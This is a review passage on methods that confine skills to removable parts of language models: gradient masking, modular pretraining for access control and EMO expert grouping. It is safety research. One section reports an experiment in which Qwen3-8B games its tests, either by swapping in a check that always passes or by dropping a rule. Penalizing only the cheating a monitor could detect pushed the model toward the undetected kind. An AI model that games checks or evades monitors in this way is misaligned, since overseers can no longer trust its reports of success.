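Suppose $u_r = v_r = v_f = 1$ and $u_f = 0.5$, and an example has input $x = 1$ and target $y = 2.5$. The model outputs 1.5, so its error is −1. The gradients are −1 for $u_r$, $v_r$ and $u_f$, and −0.5 for $v_f$. Ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise the first three weights by 0.1 and $v_f$ by 0.05. If the example has a forget label, the method discards the changes to $u_r$ and $v_r$. If it has a retain label, the method switches off the forget neuron, so the output is 1, the error is −1.5, and both retain weights rise by 0.15.

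| | Start | Forget label | No label | Retain label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_r$ | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.15 |
| $v_r$ | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.15 |
| $u_f$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| $v_f$ | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Output of the whole model | 1.5 | 1.63 | 1.84 | 1.82 |
| Output after deleting the forget neuron | 1 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.32 |

When an example has a forget label, the whole model moves towards the target, but the part that will remain after deletion learns nothing. Some of what the model learns from an unlabelled example of the forget skill survives the deletion.

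### Missing labels and leakage

A developer who can label all the text about a skill could leave that text out of training, so selective gradient masking is more useful when some labels are missing. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the skill to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish.

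Filtering worked best when it removed every Spanish story. Whenever some Spanish stories were unlabelled, masking removed more Spanish than filtering, but made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model's English was about as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

They measured leakage by comparing the amount of unlabelled Spanish the masked model saw with the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss on Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the masked model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but had the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

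Leakage fell as model size rose from 8 to 64 million parameters. Models of every size had the same number of reserved units per layer, so Spanish did not require a larger share of the neurons in larger models. But Spanish and English use largely different words, which probably makes them easier to separate than two kinds of biology.

### Removing biology

A harder test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues labelled whole articles with an automatic classifier, so articles on other subjects could still contain biology. They compared masking to two filters, a weak one that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

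They expressed each loss as a compute penalty, meaning how much less computing an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well. On biology, the penalty was 99% for masking and 95% to 96% for the filters. The methods differed more on other subjects:

| Method | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% |
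| Selective gradient masking | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the researchers replaced the removed articles with more text on other subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and preserved more of the related subjects than the strict one, but it also removed some knowledge of everything else. The results were similar when the researchers removed military history instead.

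The masked model was also slow to relearn biology. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text, the masked and strictly filtered models each needed 350 steps to match an ordinary model on biology, and the weakly filtered model needed 325. A model that had learned biology normally and then been treated with RMU, a standard method for unlearning after training, needed only 50. The masked model's slower recovery might partly reflect its poorer general knowledge. But compared with filtered models whose training was stopped early, at a similar level of general knowledge, it still recovered about as slowly as the weakly filtered one.

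However, the masked model was already bad at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%. Its 64 reserved neurons per layer had stored the subject much less well than an ordinary model would, so the experiment is closer to preventing a skill than to moving it. Looser masking with 256 reserved neurons cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%. A developer who wants a full version for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else would need a compromise something like this looser masking.

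### Larger models and other seeds

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each MLP layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. During training, text on a subject always updates that subject's module but updates the shared parameters only some of the time. Switching off a module then removes the model's ability in that subject.

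The measure was a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss, so a model with a ratio of 1 is as good as an ordinary one. With only half the training text labelled, models of 800 million parameters averaged 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 after filtering. Each figure has a margin of about 0.01 over three runs.

These runs test consistency across seeds because they differed in both initial weights and data order. The narrow margin suggests that switching off the same module had nearly the same effect each time. Individual neurons may not have had the same roles in each run, because the developer fixed only the location of the group, and the order of neurons within a module is still arbitrary.

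Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with three runs at each size below 2 billion and one run at each of the two largest. At every size, the modules' results came close to those of filtering, and larger models lost more of the removed subjects. They did not test how later training, such as instruction tuning, affects the separation.

The comparison also includes a simpler alternative, training the main model without the four subjects and then teaching each one to a separate adapter. This worked about as well as gradient routing when all the labels were available. It did worse when half the labels were missing (a ratio of 0.85), and it usually did worse when several adapters were active together.

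Alex Cloud co-wrote all three of these gradient routing papers, so the later ones are not fully independent replications. Roland and colleagues mention that another team has done similar work, storing individual facts in removable parameters.

### Models that already exist

Gradient routing can control where a trained model stores what it learns next, but it cannot move a skill the model has already learned. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues, again including Cloud, added two sets of new neurons to trained models, one to keep and one to delete. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, while trying to keep them from learning to cheat.

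In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return a test that checked its answer. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by removing one of the rules. A monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. Whenever it detected this cheating, the update changed only the neurons that would later be deleted.

Before the deletion, the model cheated in up to 38% of its answers. Afterwards it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Penalizing the cheating that the monitor detected taught the model to remove the rule instead, which it did about 26% of the time. Adding and deleting the same neurons without routing left cheating at about 22%. The routing results are averages over eight seeds, so the chosen location was useful in repeated runs here too. But the base model cheated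 occasionally before this training, and the method is not designed to remove that ability.

### Groups that form without labels

Gradient routing requires someone to name the skill before training. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, avoid this in a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts in each layer. An ordinary model of this kind chooses eight experts for each token separately, so a single document can use nearly all of them. EMO first chooses a pool for the whole document, consisting of the $d$ experts with the highest average routing probability over its $T$ tokens:

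$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ lists the probabilities of choosing each expert for token $t$. Every token must then use experts from this pool. Because documents tend to have one subject, experts that work together come to specialize in subjects such as health or politics. The training varies $d$ so that the model can work with pools of many sizes.

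The model has 14 billion parameters, of which it uses 1 billion for each token. To find the experts for mathematics, say, the researchers run a few mathematics questions through the finished model and keep the experts with the highest average probability. Even one question with some worked examples can be enough. They measured how much accuracy the model lost when it kept only the experts for the subject of the test:

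| Experts kept | EMO | Ordinary mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 point | About 10 points |
| 12.5% | About 3 points | About 15 points |

With all its experts, EMO did slightly worse than the ordinary model on four of five sets of tests and slightly better on the fifth.

Wang, Bhagia and Min do not compare the groups from separate training runs. The training rule treats all selectable experts alike, so there is no reason to expect the same expert numbers to serve mathematics in another run. The subjects might still divide among experts in a similar pattern, which researchers could test with Han and colleagues' method of comparing overlaps within each model.

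The experiments also measure what a group can do alone, but they don't measure what the model loses when that group is disabled. Even if 32 experts are enough for mathematics, the other 96 might still solve some problems. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest disabling groups to control access to risky subjects, but researchers would have to test whether this removes the skill and how quickly the model relearns it.

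EMO's document rule can also make an existing model more modular. The researchers trained a mixture-of-experts model on a trillion tokens in the ordinary way, then on another 50 billion with the rule. With 25% of its experts, this model scored 38.8% on MMLU, while a model trained with the rule from the start scored 41.4% with the same share. With all their experts, the two models scored 42.3% and 42.8%.

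### Assigned and discovered locations

The approaches differ mainly in when someone has to name the skill and in what must happen during training:

| | Search after training | Gradient routing | EMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to name the skill | After training | Before training | After training |
| Location known in advance | No | Yes | No |
| Same location in another run | Unlikely for most neurons | Yes, for the reserved group | No reason to expect it |
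| Labels for the training text | None | At least some | None |
| Use on existing models | Yes | Only for what they learn next | After substantial further training |

Gradient routing solves the problem of recurrence only for skills that the developer foresees. If someone discovers a dangerous ability after release, the developer would have to search for its units or train again with new labels. A developer could reserve units for known risks and search for the units behind any others.

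Knowing the location also does not guarantee that the skill is confined to it. If a dangerous skill depends on ordinary biology or programming, the shared parameters will learn much of what it needs from harmless text. Shilov and colleagues' results on medicine and chemistry suggest that removing a skill more cleanly can also remove much related knowledge. They also expect that a model without the knowledge could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Like Roland and colleagues, they have so far measured removal mostly by how well models predict text, which may not show whether a larger model could still carry out a dangerous task.
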